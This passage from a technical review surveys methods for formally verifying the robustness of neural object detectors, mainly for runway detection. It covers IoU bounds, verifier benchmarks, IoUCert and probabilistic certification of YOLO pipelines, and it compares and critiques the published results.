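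### Aviation guidance and the ISO standard

Airbus would need evidence of this kind to get a landing system approved. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives its guidance for machine learning in a concept paper, the second issue of which is dated March 2024. It covers Level 1 applications, which enhance what people can do, and Level 2 applications, in which people and machines work as a team. Level 2 includes systems that decide automatically under human oversight.

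A central part of the guidance is "learning assurance", the evidence that a trained model will behave as intended. There was still no settled way to provide that evidence for robustness when the agency prepared the second issue. In a presentation on its *MLEAP Project* (2023), a research project on approving machine learning, EASA listed finding means of compliance for generalization and robustness as one of its top three challenges for Level 1 and Level 2 guidance. Means of compliance are acceptable ways to show that a requirement is met. After the second issue appeared, EASA still said more research was needed to find efficient and practical ones.

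The standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is closer to what Cohen's group did. It explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness properties of neural networks, including stability over a stated domain of inputs. It is a methodology, so developers still have to decide which perturbations to cover and how much overlap to require.

### At which distance, and with which threshold?

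Those decisions are especially hard for runways, because a runway's size in the image changes so much during an approach. At t = 0.5, a square box that starts exactly on the runway tolerates a shift of about 15% of its side in each coordinate. That is 3.9 pixels for the largest runway in the test and 1.2 pixels for the smallest.

Cohen and colleagues observed this effect along one approach. With a brightness change of 0.002, the lower bound on the IoU fell to 0.34 in an image taken far from the runway. They attribute this to instability in what they call a toy model. The low bound could also come from loose intervals, or from a box that was already poor on the unaltered image. They suggest adding a safety net around the detector or training it for provability, and their IoU bound takes little enough computation to use during training.

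The test stopped at 1.08 nautical miles, but LARD's approach cone extends to 3 nautical miles. If the 70-pixel box belongs to the farthest image in the test, the same runway at that distance would cover roughly 10 pixels, and each coordinate could move by less than half a pixel. Some of this difficulty comes from shrinking the image, since the same runway covers about a hundred times as many pixels at full resolution. A network for the larger image would have far more inputs, and proving its robustness would take more computation.

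A lower IoU threshold for distant runways would make stability easier to prove, but the second stage might then receive crops without enough corners. Cohen and colleagues leave open at which distance from the runway a detector should be stable, and with which IoU threshold.

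## Missed, mislabelled and invented objects as queries for general verifiers

The Airbus method needs its own procedure for bounding the overlap between boxes. Elboher and colleagues, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Bar-Ilan University, instead rewrite the requirement so that a verifier built for classifiers can check it. The verifier can then use all its existing techniques, including attacks, linear bounds and branch and bound. They used α,β-CROWN, but other verifiers could replace it.

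### Three kinds of failure

Let $G_1,\dots,G_m$ be the true objects in an image and $D_1,\dots,D_n$ the detections on an altered copy within the distance bound. Each has a box and a class c. Elboher and colleagues define three failures, where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every":

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{missed:}\quad & n<m \;\text{ or }\; \exists i\,\forall j:\ \text{IoU}(G_i,D_j)<\tau\\
\text{mislabelled:}\quad & n<m \;\text{ or }\; \exists i\,\forall j:\ \text{IoU}(G_i,D_j)<\tau \text{ or } c(G_i)\neq c(D_j)\\
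\text{invented:}\quad & n>m \;\text{ or }\; \exists j\,\forall i:\ \text{IoU}(D_j,G_i)<\tau \text{ or } c(G_i)\neq c(D_j)
\end{aligned}
$$

A detector is robust to a failure if no image in the perturbation set satisfies the formula for that failure. The "mislabelled" formula is true whenever the "missed" formula is, so a proof that rules out mislabelling also rules out missed objects. The condition n > m covers duplicates. If a detector draws two good boxes around a single car, each box matches a true object, but there are more detections than objects.

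These formulas compare detections with the true objects, so they express correctness under perturbation. Replacing the true objects with the detector's output on the original image would make them express bounded invariance instead, and the rest of the method would work unchanged.

### Overlap as extra layers

A verifier checks conditions on a network's outputs, but a detector doesn't output an IoU. Adding a layer that computes one would require dividing one varying quantity by another, which most verifiers don't support. Elboher and colleagues avoid the division by multiplying both sides of the condition by the area of the union, which is always positive. With $A_I$ for the area of the intersection and $A_U$ for the area of the union,

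$$\text{IoU}>\tau \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad z = A_I-\tau A_U>0$$

They leave the detector's own layers alone and append new ones that compute z from the predicted box. If a box has its corner at (x, y), width w and height h, the width of the intersection is

$$w_I=\max\big(0,\ \min(x_G+w_G,\,x_D+w_D)-\max(x_G,\,x_D)\big)$$

and its height $h_I$ follows in the same way. ReLUs can compute these steps exactly, since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b) and min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). The last layers multiply widths by heights and combine the areas:

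$$z=(1+\tau)\,w_I h_I-\tau\,w_D h_D-\tau\,w_G h_G$$

The verifier then has to show that z stays positive for every image in the perturbation set, as it would for a classifier's margin.

The new condition, which Elboher and colleagues call linear, is linear in the two areas but not in the coordinates of the box. Of the three products in it, only the area of the true box is fixed. In the other two, both factors vary with the image. For example, if the predicted box is a square of side s inside a true box of 10 × 10 and τ = 0.5, then z = s² − 50. Cohen and colleagues list as difficulties that IoU is neither convex nor concave and doesn't consistently rise or fall with a coordinate. Both are still true of z, even without the division.

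### Bounding a product

α,β-CROWN can handle the products because it isn't limited to ReLU networks. As Kaulen and colleagues describe, it computes linear bounds for a wide range of nonlinear functions and can also split their input ranges into cases. The standard linear bounds for a product come from a simple observation. If w lies between $w_1$ and $w_2$, and h between $h_1$ and $h_2$, then $(w-w_1)(h-h_1)$ and $(w_2-w)(h-h_1)$ can't be negative. Multiplying these out gives

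$$h_1w+w_1h-w_1h_1\;\le\; wh\;\le\; h_1w+w_2h-w_2h_1$$

Take the earlier example of a 10 × 10 box whose edges can each move by 1, with τ = 0.5. The interval bounds on its areas prove only that z ≥ 64 − 90 = −26. The linear bounds do much better. They give

$$w_Ih_I\ge 8w_I+8h_I-64,\qquad w_Dh_D\le 8w_D+12h_D-96$$

and the lines for the ReLUs give $w_I\ge w_D/2+4$ and $h_I\ge h_D/2+4$. Putting these into the formula for z leaves

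$$z\ \ge\ 2w_D-2\ \ge\ 14$$

since the predicted box is at least 8 wide. The true minimum is also 14, so the verifier could prove the requirement without splitting anything.

Adding layers can give a better result than the optimal bound of Cohen and colleagues, which is too low to prove stability for a 10 × 10 box that slides sideways by up to 3. In the layered version, a verifier that traces its bounds back to the pixels can detect that both edges move together. The width and height then stay at 10, and z = 50 − 15|x| for a shift of x, so z is never below 5.

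The bounds loosen as the ranges grow. The lower bound on a product can be too low by up to $(w_2-w_1)(h_2-h_1)$, which is 4 if both sides range from 8 to 10 pixels and 100 if both ranges are 10 pixels wide. Splitting either range in half halves this maximum error.

### One object and one box

Elboher and colleagues wrote their formulas for any number of objects but verified only images with one object, using networks that always output one box. With m = n = 1, the formulas need no counting or search. The object is missed if IoU(G, D) < τ. Because IoU is symmetric, the same condition means that the network has output a box where there is no object, so one query on z covers both errors.

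(Taken literally, the "invented" formula also requires the right class, so with one object it is identical to the "mislabelled" formula. For runways, the only class in LARD, all three formulas coincide.)

Ruling out a wrong label takes two queries, one on z and one on the class scores. The detector passes only if both conditions hold throughout the perturbation set, so a counterexample to either fails it. The procedure first attacks both conditions, then tries a quick proof of each. If the result is still undecided, it runs the complete verifier on both queries with a time limit, doubling the limit after each unsuccessful round. If the verifier is sound and complete, so is this procedure.

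These networks always return exactly one box, so "missed" can only mean that the box is in the wrong place or has the wrong size. In the published examples, the wrong box lies inside the true one, encloses it or partly overlaps it.

For fixed lists of boxes, the same layers would be enough for several objects. If $z_{ij}$ compares true object i with detection j, and the two lists are equally long, no object is missed as long as

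$$\min_i\ \max_j\ z_{ij}>0$$

and ReLUs can compute the minimum and maximum. The difficulty is that the score cut-off and NMS make a detector's list vary from one altered image to the next. Elboher and colleagues don't formalise this post-processing and leave images with several objects to future work. Cohen and colleagues likewise name NMS and YOLO models as their next steps.

### Digits, runways and traffic signs

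The networks follow the small convolutional design of the Airbus study, with an extra output to predict the class when there is more than one class. The last two columns of the table give their accuracy on unaltered images.

| Dataset | Image size | Classes | Parameters | Correct class | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-OD (digits on black) | 90 × 90 | 10 | 2.0 million | 98.4% | 0.864 |
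| LARD (runways) | 224 × 224 | 1 | 16.9 million | – | 0.52 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 64 × 64 | 43 | 2.0 million | 83.2% | 0.732 |

Elboher and colleagues tried 17 values of ε on each of the first 100 images of each dataset, for a total of 1,700 queries per dataset for each type of failure. As expected, the verifier proved more of them as ε shrank. They measured running times for the "mislabelled" queries at the five smallest and five largest values of ε. Fewer than 12% of these queries exceeded the five-minute limit. For the others, a proof took 0.011 seconds on average and a counterexample 0.005 seconds. Intermediate values of ε are probably harder, because the perturbation is too large for an easy proof and too small for an easy attack.

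They also compared their method with Cohen's on digits and runways. The table shows how many queries each method proved, refuted or left open at τ = 0.5.

| Method | Digits: proved | Refuted | Open | Runways: proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, interval IoU | 102 | 0 | 578 | 61 | 0 | 659 |
| Intervals, exact IoU | 182 | 0 | 498 | 90 | 0 | 630 |
| CROWN-IBP, interval IoU | 207 | 0 | 473 | 235 | 0 | 485 |
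| CROWN-IBP, exact IoU | 240 | 0 | 440 | 263 | 0 | 457 |
| Added layers, α,β-CROWN | 183 | 240 | 257 | 135 | 259 | 286 |

Elboher and colleagues report that their method settles about 70% more queries than the best interval method, with 423 against 240 on digits and 434 against 263 on runways. But the runway row in their table adds up to only 394 settled queries, and to 680 queries overall where the other rows add up to 720. Both totals are 40 short, so either the proved or the refuted count is probably 40 too low.

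α,β-CROWN's whole lead comes from counterexamples. The interval methods with CROWN-IBP proved more queries than α,β-CROWN on both datasets, and on runways this would hold even if all 40 missing queries were proofs. Since α,β-CROWN begins with an attack, an interval method that ran the same attack first might have found many of the same counterexamples. If the tools are sound, no query can be both proved and refuted, so the proofs from CROWN-IBP and the counterexamples from α,β-CROWN together settle at least 480 of the 680 digit queries and 522 of the 720 runway queries.

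Elboher and colleagues don't explain the surprising result that a complete verifier proved less than a single pass of simpler bounds. Loose bounds on the products can't be the only reason, because even CROWN-IBP with plain interval arithmetic for the IoU proved more. The reported average running time for α,β-CROWN on digits is 2.7 seconds, but it would be at least 113 seconds if all 257 open queries had used their full five minutes. Unless the reported average leaves out the open queries, the verifier stopped early on many of them, which may help explain the result.

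Some of the counterexamples may also show only that the runway network is inaccurate, not that it is sensitive to small changes. Its mean IoU on unaltered images is 0.52, barely above the threshold of 0.5, so many of its boxes probably fail without any perturbation. Elboher and colleagues don't say that they removed these images, and any that remain count as refuted at every ε.

Their test of different thresholds on traffic signs supports the same conclusion. At ε = 0.0001, they proved 100 queries with τ = 0.5, 84 with τ = 0.6 and 55 with τ = 0.7. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this ε is a fortieth of a grey level, which should hardly move a box. The drop most likely occurred because many boxes already had an IoU below 0.7 with the true sign. Under bounded invariance, these would not have counted as failures. At ε = 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels, the number of counterexamples rose from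 4 to 28 to 58 as τ increased.

### The YOLO benchmark in VNN-COMP 2025

The α,β-CROWN team contributed a benchmark to VNN-COMP whose network outputs many candidate boxes, as ordinary detectors do. The network is a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller backbone, and the team trained it on adversarial examples. It divides a colour image of 52 × 52 pixels into 13 × 13 cells and predicts 5 boxes in each, or 845 boxes in all. Each box has 25 numbers: four for its position, one for its confidence and 20 for the classes.

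The benchmark's property applies to these raw outputs. It holds if, for any change within the bound, at least one box still predicts the same object with a confidence above a preset threshold. This is close to a classifier query, because a verifier only has to compare scores with a threshold and with each other. The published description doesn't mention an overlap threshold, so the verifier may not have to handle the products of widths and heights that complicate the layered IoU.

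Four tools attempted the 72 queries.

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 71 | 0 | 98.6% |
| α,β-CROWN | 61 | 0 | 84.7% |
| NeuralSAT | 52 | 0 | 72.2% |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 | 55.6% |

The competition's six-hour limit gave the tools at most five minutes per query on average. NNV's first place is in some doubt because there are counterexamples to proofs it reported on CIFAR-100. No tool found a counterexample for the YOLO network, so a false proof there would have gone unnoticed. The 61 proofs from α,β-CROWN are therefore better evidence than NNV's result of what verifiers could prove.

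A second YOLO benchmark in the competition, cctsdb-yolo, let only two input quantities vary. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT each settled all 39 queries, proving 11 and finding counterexamples for 28. With so few varying inputs, a verifier can split the input range directly, as it can for ACAS Xu.

Brückner and colleagues, who developed IoUCert, object that such queries target particular anchor boxes and leave out the rest of the detection pipeline. Suppose an image shows a car and a cyclist, and the query concerns the car. The YOLO benchmark's property holds as long as one box keeps detecting the car with enough confidence, even if the detector misses the cyclist or any of the other 844 boxes detects a pedestrian who isn't there. If the property doesn't restrict position, the car's box can also drift away from the car.

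The property is still useful because bounded invariance requires it. The final list of detections can include the car only if some candidate box reports it with a confidence above the cut-off, so a change that pushes every candidate for the car below the cut-off removes the car from the list. But if a query covers only some of the anchor boxes, a counterexample may not violate bounded invariance, because a box outside the query could still detect the car.

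## IoUCert: proofs for SSD and YOLOv3 with one object in view

In March 2026, Brückner and colleagues presented IoUCert, a verifier that accounts for all of a detector's anchor boxes and also checks where the chosen box lies. They describe it as the first to verify realistic anchor-based detectors. They tested it on small versions of SSD, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, with one object in each image. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 VNN-COMP competition still uses the previous year's YOLO property, which is weaker than the one IoUCert checks.

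### From offsets to edges

The methods of Cohen's and Elboher's groups start from a network that outputs the coordinates of a box. An anchor-based network outputs offsets, and further functions turn these into a box. In the version of YOLOv3 that Brückner and colleagues trained, the horizontal centre and the width are

$$c_x = (2\sigma(o_x) - 0.5 + p_x)\,s, \qquad w = (2\sigma(o_w))^2\,p_w\,s$$

where $o_x$ and $o_w$ are the offsets, σ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, s is the width of a grid cell in pixels, $p_x$ is the cell's position and $p_w$ is the anchor's width in cells. The centre can leave its cell by up to half a cell, and the box can grow to almost four times the width of its anchor.

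Verifiers usually replace such curves with straight lines, which loses precision. For example, YOLOv2 multiplies an anchor's width by the exponential of a width offset. If the anchor is 20 pixels wide and the offset is between −0.5 and 0.5, the smallest possible width is 20 × e^(−0.5), or 12.1 pixels. A lower line tangent to the exponential at zero falls to 0.5 at an offset of −0.5, which gives a width of 10 pixels.

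Each function increases with its offset, so IoUCert converts the two ends of the offset's interval to get the exact interval for the centre or the width, without using lines. In the example, the width lies between 12.1 and 33.0 pixels.

IoU depends on the box's edges, and each edge depends on both the centre and the width or height. Bounding each edge separately would again allow impossible boxes. Suppose the true box is 10 × 10 pixels and the detector predicts it exactly on the original image. Under perturbation, each centre coordinate can move by up to 1 pixel, and the width and height can each be anywhere from 9 to 11. Each edge can then move by up to 1.5 pixels, so separate bounds on the edges would allow a 7 × 7 box, with an IoU of 0.49, even though the width and height are never below 9.

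Brückner and colleagues keep the limits on centre and width and rewrite them in terms of the left edge $x_1$ and the right edge $x_2$:

$$2c_{\min} \le x_1+x_2 \le 2c_{\max}, \qquad w_{\min}\le x_2-x_1\le w_{\max}$$

On a graph of $x_1$ against $x_2$, the allowed pairs fill a tilted rectangle. The allowed pairs for the top and bottom edges fill a second tilted rectangle. The lowest IoU over these two regions in the example is 0.66, so the requirement holds at τ = 0.5. For the earlier box that slides sideways by up to 3 pixels without changing size, the method gives the true minimum of 0.54, whereas the Airbus bound gives 0.40.

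### The 169 candidate points

Finding the lowest IoU over these regions requires checking only certain points. As in the Airbus proof, moving an edge away from its true position lowers the IoU, so no point inside a tilted rectangle can give an extreme IoU unless an edge sits on its true position. Brückner and colleagues prove that the IoU stays constant, only rises, or only falls along a straight piece of the border, so checking the ends of each piece is enough.

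This leaves 13 candidate pairs of left and right edges. One is the true box's pair, and four are the corners of the tilted rectangle. The other eight are the points where the lines $x_1$ = true left edge and $x_2$ = true right edge cross the four lines that bound the rectangle. The top and bottom edges also have 13 candidate pairs, so there are 13 × 13 = 169 boxes, regardless of the size of the network. The algorithm skips those that break a constraint or have an impossible shape, computes the IoU of the rest, and keeps the lowest and highest values.

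These limits are the tightest possible given separate intervals for the four offsets, but the offsets may be linked. If an altered image moves the right edge outwards by 2 pixels and leaves the other edges in place, the centre moves by 1 pixel and the width grows by 2. IoUCert also allows for cases where only one of these changes occurs. Elboher's added layers can track such links.

### Which box could score highest

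Brückner and colleagues let the detector output only its highest-scoring box, and only if the score is at least 0.15. The highest-scoring box can differ between altered images, so the verifier has to account for every box that could score highest.

IoUCert first computes an interval for each box's score. Suppose that box A scores between 0.70 and 0.80, box B between 0.60 and 0.75, and box C between 0.30 and 0.65. Box A always scores at least 0.70, so C can never have the highest score, but B can. The verifier therefore bounds the IoU for A and B separately and takes the lower of the two minimums. If A's IoU is always at least 0.70 but B's could fall to 0.40, the combined minimum is 0.40.

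The algorithm then returns one of three verdicts:

- "Robust" means that the lowest IoU is at least 0.5, the winning score is always at least 0.15 and the class is always right.
- "Non-robust" means that even the highest IoU is below 0.5, that the winning score always stays below 0.15, or that the class is wrong.
- "Unknown" covers everything else, and the verifier splits the problem and tries again. In the example, splitting might show that B never outscores A, or that B's box never drifts as far as the first bound allowed.

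If too many boxes could still be selected, the verifier can split immediately without computing any IoU. The YOLOv3-tiny model used here has three anchors in each cell of two grids, giving 60 candidate boxes for a 64 × 64 pixel image and 240 for a 128 × 128 pixel image.

The rule for "non-robust" can never apply to the whole perturbation set of an image that the detector gets right, because that set includes the original image. Yet in one test on YOLOv2, the verifier found violations for all 50 images without any splitting. It must have found them by running the detector on specific altered images, as an attack does.

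### How many images held

Brückner and colleagues built IoUCert on an existing verifier, Venus, and limited each query to 30 minutes. Their SSD has 11.3 million parameters and takes 128 × 128 pixel images. They trained two YOLOv3-tiny models with about 8.7 million parameters each, one on 64 × 64 pixel images and the other on 128 × 128 pixel images. All three models detect runways in the synthetic LARD images. For YOLOv3, the group cropped the images so that the runway was at least 10 pixels in size. The YOLOv2 model is the small network from the VNN-COMP benchmark.

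IoUCert evaluates each network on 50 images that the network gets right before any change. The table shows for how many of these images the requirement holds throughout the perturbation set.

| Detector | Change | ε = 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | Brightness | 48 | 40 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SSD | Contrast | 49 | 42 | 30 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| YOLOv2 | Brightness | 50 | 47 | 28 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
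| YOLOv2 | Contrast | 50 | 50 | 48 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| YOLOv3, 64 × 64 | Brightness | 50 | 50 | 50 | 47 | 36 | 28 |
| YOLOv3, 64 × 64 | Contrast | 50 | 50 | 50 | 49 | 49 | 0 |
| YOLOv3, 64 × 64 | Motion blur | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 49 | 45 |
| YOLOv3, 128 × 128 | Brightness | 50 | 50 | 42 | 40 | 23 | 12 |
| YOLOv3, 128 × 128 | Contrast | 50 | 50 | 43 | 40 | 35 | 0 |
| YOLOv3, 128 × 128 | Motion blur | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 49 |

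Almost every image that IoUCert didn't prove robust has a known violation. IoUCert settled 5,597 of 5,600 queries, including those for three more directions of blur on YOLOv3. The other three, all for SSD at a brightness of 0.5, ran out of time. SSD took the longest, averaging 731 seconds per image at a brightness of 0.1. Queries with large values of ε took only seconds because violations were easy to find.

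Two of SSD's 50 images already fail at a brightness change of 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is at most 2.5 grey levels, which a person would hardly notice.

The larger YOLOv3 model is more accurate than the smaller one, with an mAP of 98.8% against 86.6% at an IoU threshold of 0.5, but it holds on fewer images under changes of brightness and contrast. At a brightness of 0.5, it holds on 40 images and the smaller model on 47. Resolution may not be the reason, because Brückner and colleagues chose the settings for each model separately and gave the smaller one a penalty on large weights that was ten times as strong. Smaller weights tend to make a network less sensitive to its input. Each sample also contains only images that its own model gets right, so the less accurate model may have been tested on easier ones. The random seed could also matter, as it did for Le and Cao's classifiers,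 because each model was trained only once.

### One number against 49,152

An ε of 0.3 would be enormous for an ℓ∞ ball, but these changes are much more limited. Brightness, contrast and blur each depend on a single number t. Brückner and colleagues take the exact definitions from earlier work. A common way to write the three is

$$x'(t) = x + t, \qquad x'(t) = (1+t)\,x, \qquad x'(t) = (1-t)\,x + t\,Bx$$

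where Bx is the fully blurred image. For a fixed photograph x, all three are linear in t, so a verifier can treat t as the network's only input and add a layer in front that produces the image.

The effect on the bounds is large. Suppose that the verifier has traced a lower bound back to a linear function of the pixels with coefficients $a_i$. As in the proofs for classifiers, the worst image in an ℓ∞ ball lowers this function by $\varepsilon \sum_i |a_i|$. A change of brightness moves all pixels together and lowers the function by at most

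$$\varepsilon \Big|\sum_i a_i\Big|$$

in which positive and negative coefficients cancel. A 128 × 128 colour image has 49,152 values. If the coefficients have equal size and random signs, the first amount is roughly 200 times the second.

IoUCert's main tests and appendices don't include white noise or any other change that alters each pixel independently, so a proof for brightness changes of up to 0.3 doesn't cover sensor noise of even one grey level. No useful detector could be robust to every per-pixel change of up to 0.3 (an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3), because such changes can erase a runway from the image.

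At ε = 1, no network is proved robust to contrast changes on any image. The smaller YOLOv3 model drops from 49 images at ε = 0.8 to none, because t = −1 in the formula above multiplies every pixel by zero and leaves a black image with no visible runway. For brightness, the same model is still proved robust on 28 images at ε = 1. If IoUCert had clipped pixel values at 1, the perturbation set would include a completely white image, and 28 successes would be very unlikely. Presumably it let values exceed the normal range, which preserves the differences between neighbouring pixels however bright the image becomes. A real camera saturates, so bright clouds and bright concrete merge into white, and the proofs would not cover that.

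The motion blur spreads each pixel over five pixels in a line, which is 8% of the width of a 64-pixel image and 4% of a 128-pixel image. The blur is therefore relatively weaker for the larger model, which may be why that model does slightly better under motion blur at ε = 1, with 49 images against 45.

When only one parameter varies, testing every possible image can be faster than a proof. If ε = 0.3 and brightness changes in whole grey levels, it can rise or fall by at most 76 levels, which gives 153 images including the original. A detector can run on all of them in seconds, while IoUCert took an average of 381 seconds per query for the larger YOLOv3 model at this setting. Testing becomes impractical when several parameters vary together, because 100 settings each for brightness, contrast and blur make a million combinations. IoUCert's published experiments vary only one parameter at a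 time.

### Other verifiers from 2025

Sets of images with few parameters also suit a different kind of verifier. Chowdhury, Khandelwal and D'Souza wrote a paper on verifying detectors with "set-based reachability analysis", which Chowdhury presented at a conference in Lithuania, according to IIITB's *October 2025* (2025), a news page of the International Institute of Information Technology Bangalore. Their method builds on the ImageStar, a way of describing sets of images from *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020). An ImageStar consists of a central image c, a few further images $v_i$ and linear limits on the coefficients $t_i$:

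$$x' = c + \sum_i t_i v_i$$

A brightness change needs only one more image, with the same value everywhere. Convolutions and average pooling map an ImageStar exactly, because the verifier only has to apply them to c and each $v_i$. A ReLU whose input can be positive or negative splits the set in two. An exact analysis tracks both parts, while an approximate one encloses them in a somewhat larger set. The 2020 paper verified real convolutional classifiers for small sets of inputs and lists larger sets, memory and running time as problems for future work.

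Nirala and Sarkar also published a paper in 2025 on certified runway detection with YOLO. In their experiments, Brückner and colleagues compare IoUCert only with the Airbus group's bounds, not with either method.

### Tighter bounds, but little time saved

To compare its new bounds with the Airbus bound, IoUCert put the Airbus bound into its own framework. On SSD with a brightness change of 0.02, it recorded almost 54,000 intervals for the IoU of individual boxes. The new bounds made these intervals between 51% and 65% narrower on average, depending on how wide the Airbus intervals were. The tighter intervals avoided over 95% of the further splitting where the Airbus interval was wider than 0.5, but below 1% where it was narrower.

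In complete runs at the same setting, the total number of cases the verifier explored for the 50 images fell only from 378 to 370. The average time per image fell from 114.45 to 114.12 seconds. Across all the tests on SSD and YOLOv2, the change in time ranged from a 5.4% decrease to a 4.8% increase. One likely reason is that the 54,000 intervals include boxes that could never win, and a better bound on such a box has no effect.

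Brückner and colleagues also point to the price of a tighter bound. Let n be the number of cases explored with the older bound, s the number that the new one avoids, Δc the extra time that the new bound takes in each case, and c the total time per case with the new bound. The time saved is then about

$$s\,c - n\,\Delta c$$

At a brightness of 0.02, each case took about 15 seconds, so avoiding eight of them should save about 2.5 seconds per image. The measured saving was 0.3 seconds, and the slower bound may have used up the rest. IoUCert concludes that verification works well with either bound, so these proofs did not depend on the 169 points.

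Changes to the networks mattered much more. SSD and YOLOv3 normally shrink their internal images with max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values. Brückner and colleagues replaced it with average pooling, which is linear, so a verifier can represent it exactly. To measure the effect, they trained another YOLOv3-tiny with max pooling for 64 × 64 images. It is about as accurate, with an mAP of 86.9% against 86.6% for average pooling, but much harder to verify.

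| Brightness ε | Average pooling: proved | Out of time | Mean time | Max pooling: proved | Out of time | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 0 | 3 s | 50 | 0 | 113 s |
| 0.1 | 50 | 0 | 20 s | 41 | 9 | 970 s |
| 0.3 | 50 | 0 | 56 s | 15 | 33 | 1,602 s |
| 0.5 | 47 | 0 | 90 s | 0 | 45 | 1,620 s |

A developer who wants proofs can stop using max pooling with little loss of accuracy, at least in runway detection, but the proofs don't apply to networks that still use it. For those networks, the results are closer to the view of Aubard and colleagues, who gave up on proving YOLOX robust.

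YOLOv3 also uses LeakyReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small factor such as 0.1. The verifier bounds it with two lines, as it would a ReLU, but the lower line's slope can only range from 0.1 to 1. IoUCert starts with a slope of 1 if the input interval extends further above zero than below, and 0.1 otherwise. For inputs between −2 and 5, choosing 1 instead of 0.1 cuts the area between the lines from 15.75 to 6.3.

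### One box per image

Keeping only the highest-scoring box can hide errors that the full detector makes, even when an image has one object. Brückner and colleagues argue that this simplification loses no generality in that case. NMS always keeps the highest-scoring box, so the simplified detector is right whenever the full one is. But it can also be right when the full one is wrong, so a proof about it does not carry over to the full detector. Suppose the best box lies on the runway with a score of 0.8, and a stray box lies on a nearby road with a score of 0.2. The simplified detector outputs only the runway box, while a detector with ordinary NMS and a score cut-off of 0.15 outputs both.

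The proofs show that the full detector will not miss or mislabel the runway under the tested changes, because its output always includes the winning box. They don't rule out additional boxes around objects that aren't there. A landing system that expects exactly one runway can discard every box except the winning one, but a car's detector can't do this because it may need to report several pedestrians at once.

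IoUCert cannot handle attention layers, detectors without anchors, or images with several objects. With several objects, the verifier would have to determine which boxes NMS keeps for each altered image. NMS measures the overlap between two predicted boxes, both of which can move when the image changes, but the 169 candidate points are valid only if one box stays fixed.

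## Sampling the full YOLO pipeline: a guarantee in probability

*Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) includes NMS and tests unmodified YOLO models, from YOLOv3 to YOLO11, on ordinary photographs with many objects, whereas IoUCert handles only one object per image. In exchange, it only bounds the probability that random noise makes an object disappear, and does not guarantee a result for every image in the perturbation set.

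### What the certificate promises

An object counts as found if the final list has a box of the right class whose IoU with the true box is at least τ. Let D be a distribution of altered images within the distance bound. In the main tests, D changes each pixel value independently by a random amount between −ε and ε. If the method returns "safe" for an object, then with at least 98% confidence

$$\Pr_{x'\sim D}\big(\text{the object is found in } x'\big) \ge 0.98$$

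The 0.98 in the formula allows the detector to miss the object in up to 2% of noise draws. The 98% confidence means that the method has up to a 2% chance of issuing a false certificate, because its samples may be unrepresentative. Statisticians call this kind of guarantee "probably approximately correct".

Each certificate covers one object in one photograph. If five objects in a street scene each have a certificate, the guarantee for all five together is weaker. With 90% confidence, the detector misses at least one of them in at most 10% of draws. A 2% miss rate is also high for video. At 30 frames a second, with fresh noise in every frame, it allows a miss about every 1.7 seconds.

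The property is correctness under perturbation, restricted to missed and mislabelled objects. It doesn't require one-to-one matching, and invented objects don't violate it.

### Estimating the range of outputs

The method first estimates how far noise can move the network's raw outputs. Liu and colleagues count 25,200 candidate boxes for a YOLO network given a 640 × 640 image. Each box has four numbers for position, one for confidence and 80 class scores, so the network has about 2.1 million outputs.

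The method runs the network on 30,000 noisy copies of the photograph and records, for each output, the largest deviation from its value on the clean image. It then runs the network on 5,000 new copies and finds the smallest factor c such that no output deviates by more than c times its recorded maximum. For example, if one output deviates by 1.2 times its recorded maximum and no output has a higher ratio, c is 1.2.

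The second sample determines only the number c, so the sample size needed doesn't depend on how many outputs the network has. With 99% confidence, at least 99% of noise draws give outputs inside the resulting range. Fitting a separate limit to each of the 2.1 million outputs would take a very large number of samples.

### Checking NMS over the whole range

The second part looks, without sampling, for a candidate box that guarantees detection for every combination of outputs in the range. This box must always have the right class, a score of at least 0.25 and an IoU of at least τ with the true object. NMS could still delete it in favor of another box of the same class that has at least as high a score and overlaps it by at least 0.45. The method therefore checks that every box that could replace it in this way also has an IoU of at least τ with the true object.

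These conditions are enough, because either the candidate survives or the box that replaced it is also good enough.

Suppose two pedestrians stand side by side. Box A always lies on the first, with a score between 0.60 and 0.70. Box B lies mostly on the second, with a score between 0.65 and 0.90, and has an IoU of 0.40 with the first pedestrian. If the overlap between A and B can reach 0.50, NMS may delete A and keep B, which removes the first pedestrian from the list. If the overlap can never exceed 0.44, NMS can't delete A because of B.

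The method finds the extreme overlaps with Gurobi, a commercial optimization program. It uses the same division-free overlap test as Elboher's group and narrows the threshold to within 0.00001 by repeated halving. Both boxes can move in this calculation, which IoUCert's 169 candidate points don't allow. The check takes 4.9 seconds per object on average, because simple comparisons first rule out most of the boxes.

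If a sound verifier, rather than sampling, supplied the range of outputs, the same check would give a proof for every image in the perturbation set.

### Discarding outputs that the network can't produce

The estimated range contains many combinations that never occur. For example, noise might always lower the scores of A and B together, but the range also allows A's lowest score alongside B's highest. When the second part finds a combination that makes the object disappear, the third part estimates how far that combination is from the nearest one the network can output.

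The distance from the suspect to the nearest sampled output is a poor guide. With millions of dimensions, even an output that the network can produce usually lies far from all the samples. The method therefore measures what is normal. For each of 3,000 sampled outputs, it compares the output with ten others, takes the distances to the nearest and the farthest, and divides the nearest distance by the difference between the two. Let C be the largest of these ratios. If the suspect's distances to 2,000 new outputs range from B to A, the estimate is

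$$d = \max\left(\frac{B - C\,(A-B)}{1+2C},\ 0\right)$$

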